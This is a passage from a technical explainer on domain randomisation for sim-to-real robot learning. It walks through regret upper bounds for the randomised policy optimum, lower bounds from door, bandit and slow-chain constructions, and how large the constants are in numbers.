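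Costs in this problem have no upper limit, so a controller that lets $x$ grow for ever in one environment has an infinite average cost. Training on the average therefore rules out such a controller. In the two-action example, it could produce a policy that failed completely in one environment, because the penalty for complete failure was only 100 points.

### Memory in trained networks

In practice the memory usually comes from a recurrent neural network, often an LSTM (long short-term memory). At each step the network takes the latest observation and a list of numbers it computed at the previous step, then computes an action and a new list for the next step. The list resets at the start of each episode. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so anything it learns about the real robot must be stored in this list.

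Training adjusts the weights to raise the average return, with no explicit instruction to estimate friction or apply Bayes' rule. The network may still learn to keep a memory that reflects the friction if that raises the return. Chen and colleagues write that this structure potentially lets a policy identify the properties of its environment. A simpler alternative is to give an ordinary network the last few observations and actions at every step, but it then cannot use anything older.

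The most direct comparison on a real robot comes from Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing arm. With randomised training, the policy without memory succeeded in 8 of 12 trials and the policy with memory in 25 of 28. The difference is in the expected direction, but the samples are small. If the two policies were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap this large in favour of memory about one time in ten. Memory also helps with sensor noise and delay, even in a single known environment, so some of the gain may have come from that rather than from identifying the arm's mass or the puck's friction.

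Duan and colleagues' slot-machine experiment isolates the effect of memory better, although it involves no robot. The payout rates are new in every episode, so a policy without memory can't beat random choice on average, but the network with memory did much better.

### The assumption that training succeeds

Theoretical results about domain randomisation mostly concern an ideal version of it. Chen and colleagues define an *oracle*, an imaginary procedure that takes the family and returns the history-dependent policy with the highest average return when all environments are equally likely. This policy, written $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}^{*}$, is the *randomised policy optimum*. They don't say how the oracle finds it, and they use only the fact that its average return is the highest possible. They also let the learner collect any number of simulated episodes from any environment in the family.

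The idealisation separates two causes of failure. If the policy that maximises average return has a large regret in some environment, the cause is the average objective, and longer training won't help. If a trained network has a large regret where the optimal policy doesn't, the cause is the training algorithm or the limits of the network. Theorems about the optimal policy cover only the first case. The second can occur even when the network's average return is close to the optimum. With 50 equally likely environments, a network whose average return is one point below the optimum might match the optimal policy in 49 of them and fall 50 points short in the other.

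Computing the oracle's optimum exactly is extremely hard, even when every transition probability is known. Kwon and colleagues cite proofs that this problem is PSPACE-hard and that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely for either. Approximate methods exist, but the running time of the one they describe grows exponentially with M.

Learning from episodes adds a further difficulty. Kwon and colleagues prove that for some latent MDPs, any learner needs at least on the order of

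$$\frac{(SA/M)^M}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to find a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For a fixed M this grows like $(SA)^M$.

The proof uses a kind of combination lock. Episodes last M steps, and the agent can earn a reward only in the first environment, by choosing the right action at every step. A wrong action there leads to a dead end. If this were the only environment, the agent could find the combination one step at a time. But the other environments also have dead ends, arranged so that the chance of hitting one at any step is the same whatever the agent does. All wrong combinations therefore produce the same observations with the same probabilities, and a failed attempt rules out only that one combination. With ten actions and ten environments, there are ten billion combinations.

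### What makes learning feasible

The lock is hard because the learner does not know which environment it is in. Kwon and colleagues show that the difficulty largely disappears if the environment is revealed at the end of each episode and the learner can compute good policies from a known model. Their bound then implies that the number of episodes needed grows only in proportion to M, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the lock with ten actions and ten environments, the learner could ignore every episode outside the first environment and test one action at a time, which takes at most about 1,000 episodes on average.

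The environment's parameters are always available in simulation, because the simulator drew them. The training algorithm can use them even though the finished policy won't have them on the real robot. This weakens the $(SA)^M$ bound as an objection to domain randomisation, at least for training methods that use the parameters. The bound still applies to an algorithm that sees only observations and rewards. Computing the optimum remains difficult in both cases.

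For learners without this information, Kwon and colleagues require that, for every state and action, the probabilities of what happens next differ between any two environments by a total of at least $\delta$. For example, if an action succeeds with probability 0.5 in one environment and 0.6 in another, the total difference over success and failure is 0.2. With this separation and a reasonably accurate initial model, the learner can work out which environment it was in from a fairly short episode. The required length grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of states, but it grows roughly with the fourth power of $1/\delta$, so halving $\delta$ makes the required episode about 16 times longer.

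In tests by Kwon and colleagues, the method's success depended on the initial model. They used random problems with 7 environments, 15 states, 3 actions and episodes of 30 steps. With a good initial model, the method did as well as when the environments were revealed, but with a poor one it settled on a worse policy. They also give a way to build the initial model from scratch, under further conditions. On a smaller problem with three environments, this took a million short episodes and about 5,000 longer ones, and it failed when $\delta$ was below 0.2.

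Few robot simulators would meet the separation condition. The friction of a table has no effect on an arm moving through the air, so two friction settings look identical in most states. Kwon, Mannor and colleagues later removed the condition in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024). Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data so far, looks for a policy whose outcomes these models predict differently, runs it and discards the models that were wrong. It needs a number of episodes that is a polynomial in S and A raised to the power M, which matches the lower bound up to polynomial factors. Earlier general methods needed on the order of $A^H$ episodes, about $10^{30}$ for two actions and 100 steps. The new result is a large improvement for two or three environments but offers little for a simulator with continuous parameters, where M is infinite.

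Recurrent policies trained in such simulators often work on real robots, so practical families must be much easier than the combination lock. That doesn't show training finds the randomised policy optimum, because on a real task nobody knows the optimum's average return.

### Gradient methods in linear-quadratic control

Linear-quadratic control (LQR, for linear-quadratic regulator) is simple enough to allow proofs about gradient training. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus random noise, and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the control, averaged over a long run. A standard method gives the best controller for one known system. No closed-form solution is known for the average over several systems, so researchers use gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the controller in the direction that lowers the average cost.

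Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, gave the first proof that policy gradient reaches the best memoryless linear controller for a fixed sample of systems. With a single system, a controller at which the gradient is nearly zero is always close to optimal, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor one. The sum of several systems' cost functions need not have this property. Fujinami and colleagues recover it by assuming that the systems are very similar. Even in the most favourable case, the matrices describing any two systems may differ by at most two millionths. In a one-dimensional system with $a=1$, randomising $a$ by ±5% would produce differences of up to 50,000 times this limit.

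The method also needs a starting controller that stabilises every sampled system and has a cost at most eight times the optimum. Fujinami and colleagues find one by *discount annealing*. They begin training with future costs discounted so heavily that doing nothing is acceptable, then reduce the discounting in stages and improve the controller at each stage.

Practical domain randomisation keeps drawing new environments instead of reusing a fixed sample. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) prove in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* that this version gets within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the best memoryless controller with high probability, though more steps may bring no further progress. Their result also requires very similar systems and a good starting point, and they call the similarity conditions very restrictive.

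Their experiment, however, goes well beyond those conditions. They balanced a simulated pole on a cart, with pole lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, and repeated the training 1,000 times. Sampling eight new systems at each gradient step gave controllers with lower average cost and less variation between runs than training on eight fixed systems, but took 40.5 seconds instead of 33.1. Gradient methods can evidently work outside what the proofs cover, but the experiment doesn't establish how close these controllers came to the optimum. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) replaces the plain gradient step with one that evaluates the current controller on every sampled system, then solves an equation for a better controller.

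Fujinami and colleagues (2026) extend the convergence proof to linear controllers that remember a fixed number of past states. The algorithm finds a starting point by gradually lengthening the memory during training. It produces the best controller of this type, which may still perform worse than the randomised policy optimum, because the optimum can use its whole history in any way. They describe finding that optimum as generally intractable.

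The proof still requires the systems to be close together, so it doesn't cover the paper's own example with $a=\pm1.1$, where the controller needs memory to stabilise the system. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge that their condition excludes some families of systems that a single controller could stabilise, and they don't know whether a better proof could remove the condition.

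## How much a randomised policy can lose when the family is finite

The convergence proofs for linear systems concern how to reach a policy with a high average return. Chen and colleagues assume that the policy with the highest average return has been found, and bound how much it can lose in the real environment. They presented their work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), on imitation learning in which the policy may stop early, cites it for the bound on uniform domain randomisation.

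### What the bounds assume

For a finite family, Chen and colleagues make four main assumptions:

- The real environment is one of the M environments in the family.
- Every environment has a diameter of at most D, so the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.
- Training draws each environment with probability 1/M.
- Training finds the randomised policy optimum exactly.

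They defend the limit on the diameter with the example of a mechanical arm, which needs a constant time to change its position or angle. The assumption fits badly where mistakes are permanent, as when a robot hand drops a block on the floor and can't pick it up. Without the limit, the regret of the optimum can grow in proportion to H.

Exact optimisation is PSPACE-hard in general, but it becomes easier when the environments differ clearly. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, give an algorithm for such families that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than a polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. They also prove, under a standard conjecture about computation, that no algorithm can do much better.

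The model also lets the policy see the exact state, which a robot with a camera or noisy sensors does not. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), a later paper with three of the same authors, counts this among the model's limitations.

### From one good policy to a bound on the optimum

Since only the average return of the randomised policy optimum is known, Chen and colleagues compare it with a policy whose behaviour they can describe. Their Lemma 1 makes the connection:

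*If some policy $\hat\pi$ has regret at most C in every environment of the family, then the randomised policy optimum has regret at most MC in any one of them.*

To prove it, write $R_m(\pi)$ for the regret of policy $\pi$ in environment $m$. Since the best possible returns are the same whatever the policy, the policy with the highest average return also has the lowest mean regret. Therefore

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R_m(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}^{*})\;\le\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R_m(\hat\pi)\;\le\; C,$$

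where the last step holds because each of the M regrets of $\hat\pi$ is at most C. Multiplying by M shows that the regrets of the optimum add up to at most MC. None of them is negative, since no policy can beat the best return in an environment. So no single one can exceed MC, and the real environment is one of the M.

In the example of the robot on three floors, policy X had regrets of 5, 5 and 8. With C = 8 and M = 3, the lemma limits the optimum's regret to 24 on any floor. The proof lowers this limit to 18, because the regrets of X add up to 18 and those of the optimum can't add up to more.

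The optimum reaches the limit of MC only if all of its loss falls in one of the M environments, and the lemma doesn't show that this ever happens.

By the same argument, if training draws environment $m$ with probability $w_m$ instead of $1/M$, the limit for that environment becomes $C/w_m$. Similarly, if the trained policy's average return is $\eta$ below the optimum, the limit rises from $MC$ to $M(C+\eta)$.

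The remaining step is to find a policy with a small C. This policy may use everything known about the family, including all the transition probabilities, but not the identity of the real environment. The proof only requires that the policy exist, so it never has to run on a robot. Chen and colleagues construct one such policy for environments that a test can tell apart and another for environments that may be nearly identical.

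### Elimination by likelihood tests

Suppose that for every pair of environments there is at least one state and action for which the probabilities of the next state differ by a total of at least $\delta$. This is much weaker than the condition of Kwon and colleagues, who required such a difference at every state and action. For example, two friction settings need to differ only when the arm pushes the puck.

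The comparison policy then works by elimination:

1. Start with all M environments as candidates.
2. Take two candidates, and find the state and action for which their predictions differ most.
3. Go to that state, take that action and record which state follows. Do this $n_0$ times.
4. Calculate how probable the recorded results are under each of the two candidates, and discard the one that makes them less probable.
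5. Repeat from step 2 until one candidate is left, then follow the best policy for it until the episode ends.

In step 3 the agent must reach a chosen state without knowing the quickest route, which depends on the environment. It tries the quickest route for each of the M environments in turn, for 2D steps each. The route for the real environment takes at most D steps on average, so the agent arrives within 2D steps of starting it at least half the time. One round of all M routes takes at most 2DM steps, and on average the agent needs no more than two rounds.

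If both candidates in a test are wrong, it doesn't matter which one the agent discards. If one of them is the real environment, the likelihood favours it more clearly as results accumulate. Chen and colleagues show that the agent keeps the real environment after a test with probability at least 1 − 1/(MH) if $n_0$ is a constant times $\log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)/\delta^4$, where S is the number of states.

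The agent loses at most one point per step during the M − 1 tests. Afterwards it can lose up to 2D more because the tests may have left it in an unfavourable state. The chance of having discarded the real environment is at most 1/H, and the loss in that case is at most H, which adds one point to the expected loss. Nearly all the regret therefore comes from the tests:

$$C=O\!\left(\frac{DM^2\log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right).$$

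The symbol O means "at most a constant times". Lemma 1 multiplies this by M, which gives Theorem 1:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}^{*})=O\!\left(\frac{DM^3\log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right).$$

The bound grows only with the cube of the logarithm of H, so it rises slowly as episodes get longer. With 3 environments, 100 states and $\delta=0.2$, doubling the episode from one million to two million steps raises the bound by about 12%.

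However, the bound starts out very large. No policy can lose more than H, so a bound above H is uninformative. With D = 10, the same family and a hidden constant of 1, the bound in Theorem 1 is below H only when episodes are longer than about 3.3 billion steps.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on M and $\delta$ may not be tight. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* reports a refined analysis with $\log(MH)$ in place of the three logarithms. A short calculation supports a reduction of this kind. Let $p$ and $q$ be the next-state probabilities under the real environment and its rival. The chance that $n$ draws from $p$ make $q$ look at least as likely is at most

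$$\Big(\sum_{s'}\sqrt{p(s')\,q(s')}\Big)^{n}\le e^{-n\delta^2/8}.$$

So $8\log(MH)/\delta^2$ repetitions per test are enough, and the comparison policy needs no other change. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 3.3 billion steps to about 2.3 million, with all constants included.

### Optimistic elimination

Likelihood tests don't help when two environments are nearly identical, because as $\delta$ shrinks the tests eventually take longer than the episode. But a policy can do well in an environment without identifying it. Chen and colleagues' other comparison policy keeps acting on a guess about the environment until predictions based on that guess are clearly wrong.

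The policy uses two quantities for each environment $m$, both determined by its transition probabilities and rewards. The first, $\rho_m$, is the best achievable average reward per step over an endless run. The second, the bias $\lambda_m(s)$, is roughly the advantage in total reward that an agent gets from being in state $s$. In an environment of diameter $D$, the bias lies between 0 and $D$.

1. Start with all M environments as candidates, and adopt the one with the highest $\rho_m$.
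2. Follow the best policy for the adopted candidate.
3. After each step, take the average head start that the candidate predicted for the next state and subtract the head start of the state that actually followed. Keep a running total of these errors.
4. If the total after $h$ steps is larger in size than $D\sqrt{2h\log(2MH)}$, discard the candidate, adopt the remaining one with the highest $\rho_m$, and start a new total.

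In the real environment the errors average out to zero, so their total fluctuates randomly and rarely exceeds the limit. A wrong candidate's errors may mostly have the same sign, so their total can keep growing. With D = 10, M = 3 and an episode of 100,000 steps, the limit allows an average error of 1.6 per step over a candidate's first 1,000 steps, but only 0.5 over its first 10,000.

A wrong candidate does little harm while it stays within the limit. For the adopted candidate $k$, the standard equation for average reward (the Bellman equation) gives

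$$\rho_k-r_t=\mathbb{E}_k\big[\lambda_k(s_{t+1})\big]-\lambda_k(s_t),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average that candidate $k$ predicts. Adding this up over the steps for which the agent follows candidate $k$, most of the head starts cancel. The total shortfall from $\rho_k$ is then at most the running total of errors plus D. As long as the real environment is still a candidate, $\rho_k$ is at least as high as the best average reward in the real environment, because the agent always adopts the highest. The shortfall from what was really achievable is therefore no larger.

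If the agent follows the candidates for $h_1,\dots,h_M$ steps, it loses at most about $D\sqrt{2h_k\log(2MH)}$ on each, plus D. The sum of the square roots is largest when all M periods have the same length, H/M, which makes it $\sqrt{MH}$. Together with a further random term of the same order or smaller, this gives

$$C=O\big(D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}\big).$$

This is a bound on accumulated loss over an endless run. Converting it into regret over one episode adds only D. It holds whichever member of the family is the real environment, as Lemma 1 requires. Multiplying by M gives Theorem 2:

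$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}^{*})=O\big(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\big).$$

The regret can grow roughly with the square root of the episode length H, so the regret per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. No policy can achieve regret that grows more slowly than the square root of H for every family.

Knowing the family gives a learner a bound, in Theorem 2, that doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. UCRL2, a learning algorithm that starts without this knowledge, has a bound of about $DS\sqrt{AT}$ over T steps, where A is the number of actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the factor $S\sqrt{A}$ is about 3,200, while the factor $M^{3/2}$ in Theorem 2 is 1,000 for a family of 100 environments. The advantage disappears at about 215 environments, but without the extra factor M from Lemma 1 it would hold for much larger families.

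### The bounds in numbers

Theorem 2 doesn't require a separation condition and has a much smaller coefficient than Theorem 1, so it's more useful for episodes of ordinary length. The table gives the episode length at which each bound falls below H, assuming natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1. The times assume 25 steps per second, the rate of Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing arm.

| Family | Optimistic elimination | Randomised policy optimum |
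|---|---|---|
| D = 10, M = 3 | 2,700 steps (2 minutes) | 31,000 steps (21 minutes) |
| D = 40, M = 100 | 3.1 million steps (35 hours) | 4.7 × 10¹⁰ steps (60 years) |

Below these lengths, the bounds allow a policy to lose everything, and just above them they are still loose. In the small family, the optimum needs an episode of about 4.4 million steps, or two days, before Theorem 2 limits its regret to a tenth of H. Setting the constant to 1 is also generous, because the proof contains a factor of at least $\sqrt{2}$, which would roughly double every length in the table.

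The puck-pushing episodes lasted 100 steps, so Theorem 2 can't explain why that policy transferred. The theorem doesn't predict failure either, because its upper bound has to hold for even the worst family with the given D and M. In the example of ten environments with ten actions, a policy that tried the actions in turn had regrets of 0 to 9 in episodes of 100 steps. Those regrets add up to 45, so the proof of Lemma 1 limits the optimum's regret to 45 in any environment. A simple policy with known regrets can therefore give a useful bound for a particular family even when the general theorems don't.

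In both settings, the proven regret bound for the comparison policy is M times smaller than the bound for the optimum, the policy that domain randomisation aims for. The comparison policy may not do better on a robot, because the optimum has the higher average return by definition, and the factor M may only reflect how little Lemma 1 assumes about the optimum. But an engineer who cares about the guarantee would choose the comparison policy. It's also easier to compute for a small finite family, since it requires solving M ordinary MDPs instead of a PSPACE-hard problem.

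Neither comparison policy is practical for most robots. Both need exact transition probabilities for each environment, but a physics simulator normally supplies only samples, and a robot's states and parameters are continuous. In principle, training can still avoid the factor M by minimising worst-case regret instead. The resulting policy has worst-case regret no higher than that of any comparison policy, so it is at most C. Hu and colleagues use this fact in their analysis of linear systems.

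### Infinite families

If friction can take any value in a range, the family's size M is infinite and the probability of drawing exactly the real value is zero, so Theorem 2 gives no useful bound. Chen and colleagues replace 1/M with the share of the family that lies close to the real environment.

They measure closeness with a distance between environments. Let $\nu_\varepsilon$ be the probability that training draws an environment within distance $\varepsilon$ of the real one. Their smoothness condition is that, within some neighbourhood of the real environment, the return of the randomised policy optimum changes by at most L times the distance between two environments. Theorem 4 then states

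$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}^{*})=O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e H\log(H\mathcal{N})}}{\nu_\varepsilon}+L\varepsilon\right).$$

Two measures of the family's complexity replace M under the square root. The covering number $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of functions needed to approximate the predictions of every environment to within 1/H. The eluder dimension $d_e$ is roughly the length of the longest series of observations in which each one can reveal something that the earlier ones did not determine. Neither exceeds M in a finite family. With $\varepsilon=0$ and $\nu_\varepsilon=1/M$, the formula reduces to Theorem 2.

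The comparison policy is again optimistic. It fits a model to all its observations by least squares, keeps the environments whose predictions are close to the fitted model's, and acts as if it were in the most favourable of these. It changes this choice only when the new observations carry about as much information as the old ones, because it can lose up to D points with each switch.

Theorem 4, as printed, also needs the best possible return to be smooth, which doesn't follow from smoothness of the trained policy's return. Suppose one action earns a point per step in the real environment and nothing in any other, while a second action earns half a point per step everywhere. The real environment has probability zero, so the optimal policy under randomisation always takes the second action. Its return is the same in every environment, which makes $L$ zero and lets all environments count as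 close, but its regret in the real one is $H/2$. The proof compares the policy's return in each nearby environment with the best return in the real one, and treats the difference as regret. If the best possible return is also smooth with the same $L$, the argument works with $2L\varepsilon$ instead of $L\varepsilon$.

The theorem is less useful to an engineer when the share $\nu_\varepsilon$ is small, because the bound is divided by it. Suppose training draws friction uniformly between 0.2 and 0.6, the real value is 0.4, and "close" means within 0.01. Then 5% of the draws are close, which multiplies the bound by 20. With ten independent parameters, each close in 5% of draws, the factor is about $10^{13}$. Hu and colleagues make this objection to Theorem 4. They say it relies on a constant probability of drawing a simulator very close to the real system, which they think hardly ever holds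 in continuous domains.

A looser definition of "close" raises both the share and $L\varepsilon$. The $L\varepsilon$ term matters more in long episodes, because a small difference in dynamics can reduce the reward slightly at every step, so $L$ may grow in proportion to $H$. If it does, and $k$ parameters vary independently, the bound with the best $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $H^{1-\frac{1}{2(k+1)}}$, ignoring logarithms. The power is 0.75 for one parameter. For ten, it is over 0.95, which is barely better than losing a fixed amount at every step.

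### When the real environment is outside the family

If no setting of the simulator reproduces the real system exactly, Lemma 1 still bounds the regret in every simulated environment, but the regret on the real system is not one of the M terms in the sum.

Some of the guarantee survives if the real system is close enough to a member of the family. Suppose that for every state and action the next-state probabilities in the two differ by a total of at most $\varepsilon$. At each step there is then a chance of at most $\varepsilon/2$ that the two environments produce different next states, and a difference at step $h$ can change the return by at most the remaining H − h points. Over an episode, the return of any fixed policy changes by at most $\varepsilon H^2/4$. So does the best possible return, and the regret in the real environment is at most

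$$MC+\frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}.$$

In an episode of 100 steps, a mismatch of $\varepsilon=0.002$ adds at most 10 points. At 31,000 steps, where Theorem 2 becomes informative for the small family, the same mismatch could add as much as 961,000 points, far more than $H$. The theorems need long episodes, but over long episodes even small modelling errors can make their guarantees uninformative. The $H^2$ term is pessimistic for policies that recover quickly from surprises, but a policy with memory might misidentify its environment after one strange observation and act wrongly from then on.

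The comparison policies also depend on the real environment being one of the candidates. Elimination by likelihood tests always leaves one candidate, and the agent then follows that candidate's best policy without checking the candidate again. With optimistic elimination, the agent keeps checking, but if every candidate predicts badly, it eventually discards them all, and the algorithm doesn't specify what to do next.

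Safety limits are more fragile than returns. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which the agent must keep an expected cost, such as damage, below a fixed budget. The real environment isn't in the family, but every simulator can be arbitrarily close to it. Under any training distribution, domain randomisation learns to take the action with the higher reward, which meets the budget in simulation but exceeds it in reality. Only the other action is safe. When the simulators are very close to the real environment, the excess cost is small, so the example matters most where the budget is a hard limit.

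Engineers have other options when no setting of the simulator matches reality. Rizvi and Tomar cite AdaptSim, a method that adjusts the simulator to improve task performance rather than to reproduce the real motion. Its developers argue that this can beat exact matching of the dynamics when part of the mismatch is irreducible. Rizvi and Tomar also cite a study by Valassakis and colleagues, in which policies trained by simply applying random forces to simulated objects were competitive with policies that adapt online. Random forces expose the policy to disturbances that none of the simulator's parameters describe. In either case, Chen and colleagues' theorems cover the real system only if it belongs to the resulting family.

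## Losses that no policy can avoid

Theorem 2 limits how much the optimal policy under domain randomisation can lose, but another policy might lose less. Chen and colleagues also prove lower bounds that hold for every policy, however it was trained, even if its designer knows every environment in the family exactly. One bound covers an agent that makes a choice it can't undo, and the other covers an agent that can recover from any mistake but needs many steps to find out which environment it is in.

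### Irreversible choices

Suppose a robot stands in front of M doors. One of them leads to a room where it earns a point at every step. The other rooms give no points, and no room has an exit. The M environments differ only in which door is the good one. The robot picks a door at step 1, crosses a short passage at step 2 and can earn points from step 3, so the best possible return is H − 2 in every environment.

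This is the family behind Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1. Nothing the robot observes before choosing depends on the environment, so memory doesn't help. A policy that picks door $m$ with probability $q_m$ has regret $(1-q_m)(H-2)$ in environment $m$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the mean regret is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(1-q_m)(H-2)=\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)(H-2).$$

The largest regret is at least the mean, so no policy can have a worst-case regret below that mean, which is about $(1-1/M)H$ in a long episode. With ten doors and 100 steps, the mean is 88.2 points. In the earlier example of ten actions, a policy that tried them in turn never lost more than 9 points, because each wrong action used up only one step.

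Every policy has the same mean regret, so optimising the average doesn't favour any of them. Training could return a policy that always takes the first door, which has a regret of 0 in one environment and 98 in the other nine. Picking a door at random has the lowest possible worst-case regret, but that is still 88.2.

The bound on the diameter rules out this family. If the robot could get back from a wrong room in about D steps, it could try the doors in turn and lose about D points for each wrong one, or at most about (M − 1)D in total, however long the episode. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduce the diameter for the same reason, since a learner that explores may end up in a bad part of the environment and need up to D steps to get out. A finite diameter does not limit the loss in this way if D is longer than the episode.

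An irreversible choice causes this loss only if the policy must make it before it can learn which environment it is in. If the robot could look through a keyhole first, its regret would be close to zero even though the rooms have no exit. A robot hand that might drop a block for good is better off than the robot at the doors if it can squeeze the block gently to feel how slippery it is before lifting it.

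### A lower bound when every mistake is reversible

Theorem 3 keeps the limit D on the diameter. For S states and A actions, its other conditions are:

- A is at least 10.
- M is at least 100 and at most SA.
- D is at least $20\log_A M$.
- H is at least DM.

For any history-dependent policy, there is a family of M environments that includes one where the policy's regret is at least a constant times $\sqrt{DMH}$.

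With D = 40, M = 100, H = 1,000,000 and the constant set to 1, the bound is about 63,000 points out of a possible million. Ten actions are enough to meet the conditions, since $20\log_{10}100 = 40$. The true constant must be less than 1, because at the shortest permitted episode, H = DM, a constant of 1 would mean losing all $\sqrt{DMH}=H$ points, while every policy earns about half the points in the family that the proof uses.

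### One good arm among M

The proof starts with a multi-armed bandit, a row of M slot machines called arms. Pulling an ordinary arm gives 1 point with probability ½. One arm gives 1 point with probability ½ + ε, and the environments differ only in which arm that is. The policy may depend on ε and M.

After $n$ pulls of each, the better arm leads an ordinary one by $n\varepsilon$ points on average, while luck typically shifts an arm's total by about $\sqrt n/2$. The lead stands out only when $n$ is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Searching all M arms therefore takes about $M/\varepsilon^2$ pulls. Each pull of a wrong arm loses ε, so the search costs about $M/\varepsilon$. Alternatively, the policy can ignore the difference and lose at most $\varepsilon H$. A large ε makes the search cheap and a tiny ε makes it unnecessary. The hardest value is where the two costs are equal:

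$$\frac{M}{\varepsilon}=\varepsilon H\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon=\sqrt{M/H},\qquad \text{loss}\approx\sqrt{MH}.$$

For 100 arms and a million pulls, ε is 0.01. A policy that divided its pulls equally would try each arm 10,000 times. The better arm would win about 5,100 times and an ordinary one about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Of the 99 ordinary arms, about two would reach 5,100 wins by luck, so the policy couldn't be sure which arm was best. A policy that drops bad arms early does better, but only by a constant factor.

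### From slot machines to slow chains

The bandit example gives a lower bound of $\sqrt{MH}$, without the factor of D. Its environments also differ in the rewards of their arms, whereas Chen and colleagues' model has one reward function for the whole family. Chen and colleagues fix both problems with a construction by Jaksch and colleagues, in which only the transitions differ and the agent moves slowly between states.

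The basic unit is a chain of two states. The agent earns 1 point per step in the upper state and nothing in the lower one. From the upper state, every action drops it with probability 1/D, so it stays there for D steps on average. In the lower state, an ordinary action lifts it with probability 1/D, and one good action does so with probability 1/D + ε. With ordinary actions the agent spends half its time in the upper state. With the good action, the share is

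$$\frac{1/D+\varepsilon}{2/D+\varepsilon}\approx\frac12+\frac{\varepsilon D}{4}.$$

Missing the good action therefore costs about $\varepsilon D/4$ per step, while a wrong arm in the bandit cost only ε. Rare events also vary less in absolute terms. After $n$ tries, luck shifts the number of lifts by about $\sqrt{n/D}$, so the agent needs about $1/(D\varepsilon^2)$ tries per action to recognise the good one. Leaving out constant factors, it has H/M tries for each of M candidate actions. The hardest ε is then about $\sqrt{M/(DH)}$, and the loss is about

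$$\varepsilon D\times H=\sqrt{DMH}.$$

In the example with D = 40, this ε raises the chance of a lift from 2.5% to 2.66%.

A single state has only A actions, so hiding one good action among M candidates can take many states. Jaksch and colleagues use S/2 copies of the chain, only one of which contains a good action. They connect the lower states in a tree so the agent can walk from copy to copy. The conditions of Theorem 3 follow from this design. SA must be at least M so that there are enough places for the good action, and $D\ge 20\log_A M$ keeps the walk through the tree within the diameter. H ≥ DM gives the agent an average of at least D steps per candidate.

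Jaksch and colleagues first make the agent's task easier to turn the rough calculation into a proof. They merge all the lower states into one, so the agent can switch between copies without using any steps. The best achievable reward per step stays the same, so any loss that is unavoidable in the merged version is also unavoidable in the original.

The proof then uses a reference environment in which no action is good. The policy spends about half its steps there in the lower state, so it tries each of the M candidates about H/(2M) times on average. Making one candidate slightly better only slightly changes what the policy observes, and a lemma bounds the resulting change in its behaviour. For the chosen ε, the policy takes the good action in only about a tenth of all steps, averaged over the M environments. The best policy takes the good action whenever it is in the lower state, which is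 nearly half of all steps.

Chen and colleagues give a short proof that reuses Jaksch and colleagues' analysis. A policy that knows the family has to find one good state-action pair among M, rather than among SA as Jaksch and colleagues' learner did, so the same analysis gives $\sqrt{DMH}$. Converting the original bound on accumulated loss to regret over one episode lowers it by at most D.

### Whether the policy or the family comes first

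As worded, Theorem 3 means only that each policy has some family that is bad for it, and the family can depend on the policy. That would be of little use for domain randomisation, where the engineer knows the family and trains a policy for it. Unsurprisingly, a policy trained for icy floors can do badly on a family of carpets. A useful lower bound needs one family that is bad for every policy, including policies trained for that family.

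The proof establishes this stronger version, because its M environments depend on S, A, D, M and H but not on the policy. Only which of them is the real environment depends on the policy.

Even that choice isn't essential, because Jaksch and colleagues draw the good action uniformly at random and prove a lower bound on the expected loss over the draw, which is the *mean* regret over the family. On this family, then, domain randomisation with perfect optimisation still loses on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$ on average. The worst-case regret can't be lower than the mean, so a training method that targets the worst case can't get below that either.

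The theorem also fixes the episode length H before the simulator family is chosen. The hardest ε shrinks as H grows, so each H has its own hard family, and the theorem doesn't show that regret in one fixed family keeps growing like $\sqrt H$. Jaksch and colleagues prove that the expected loss of their algorithm, UCRL2, in any one fixed environment eventually grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

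Theorem 3 doesn't contradict Theorem 1, whose bound depends on H only through logarithms when the separation δ is fixed. In the hard family, δ is 2ε, or about $2\sqrt{M/(DH)}$, which is 0.003 in the example. Theorem 1 divides by $\delta^4$, so its bound for this family grows faster than $H^2$ and is uninformative.

### How much the constants matter

The proven constants are far below 1. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a standard monograph, proves the bandit bound with a constant of 1/20. Jaksch and colleagues' constant is 0.015, but their chains have a diameter of only D/4, to leave room for the tree, which reduces the constant in front of $\sqrt{DMH}$ to 0.0075. For M = 100 and H = 1,000,000, the bounds are:

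| | Constant set to 1 | Proven constant |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, $\sqrt{MH}$ | 10,000 | 500 |
| Chains with D = 40, $\sqrt{DMH}$ | 63,000 | 470 |

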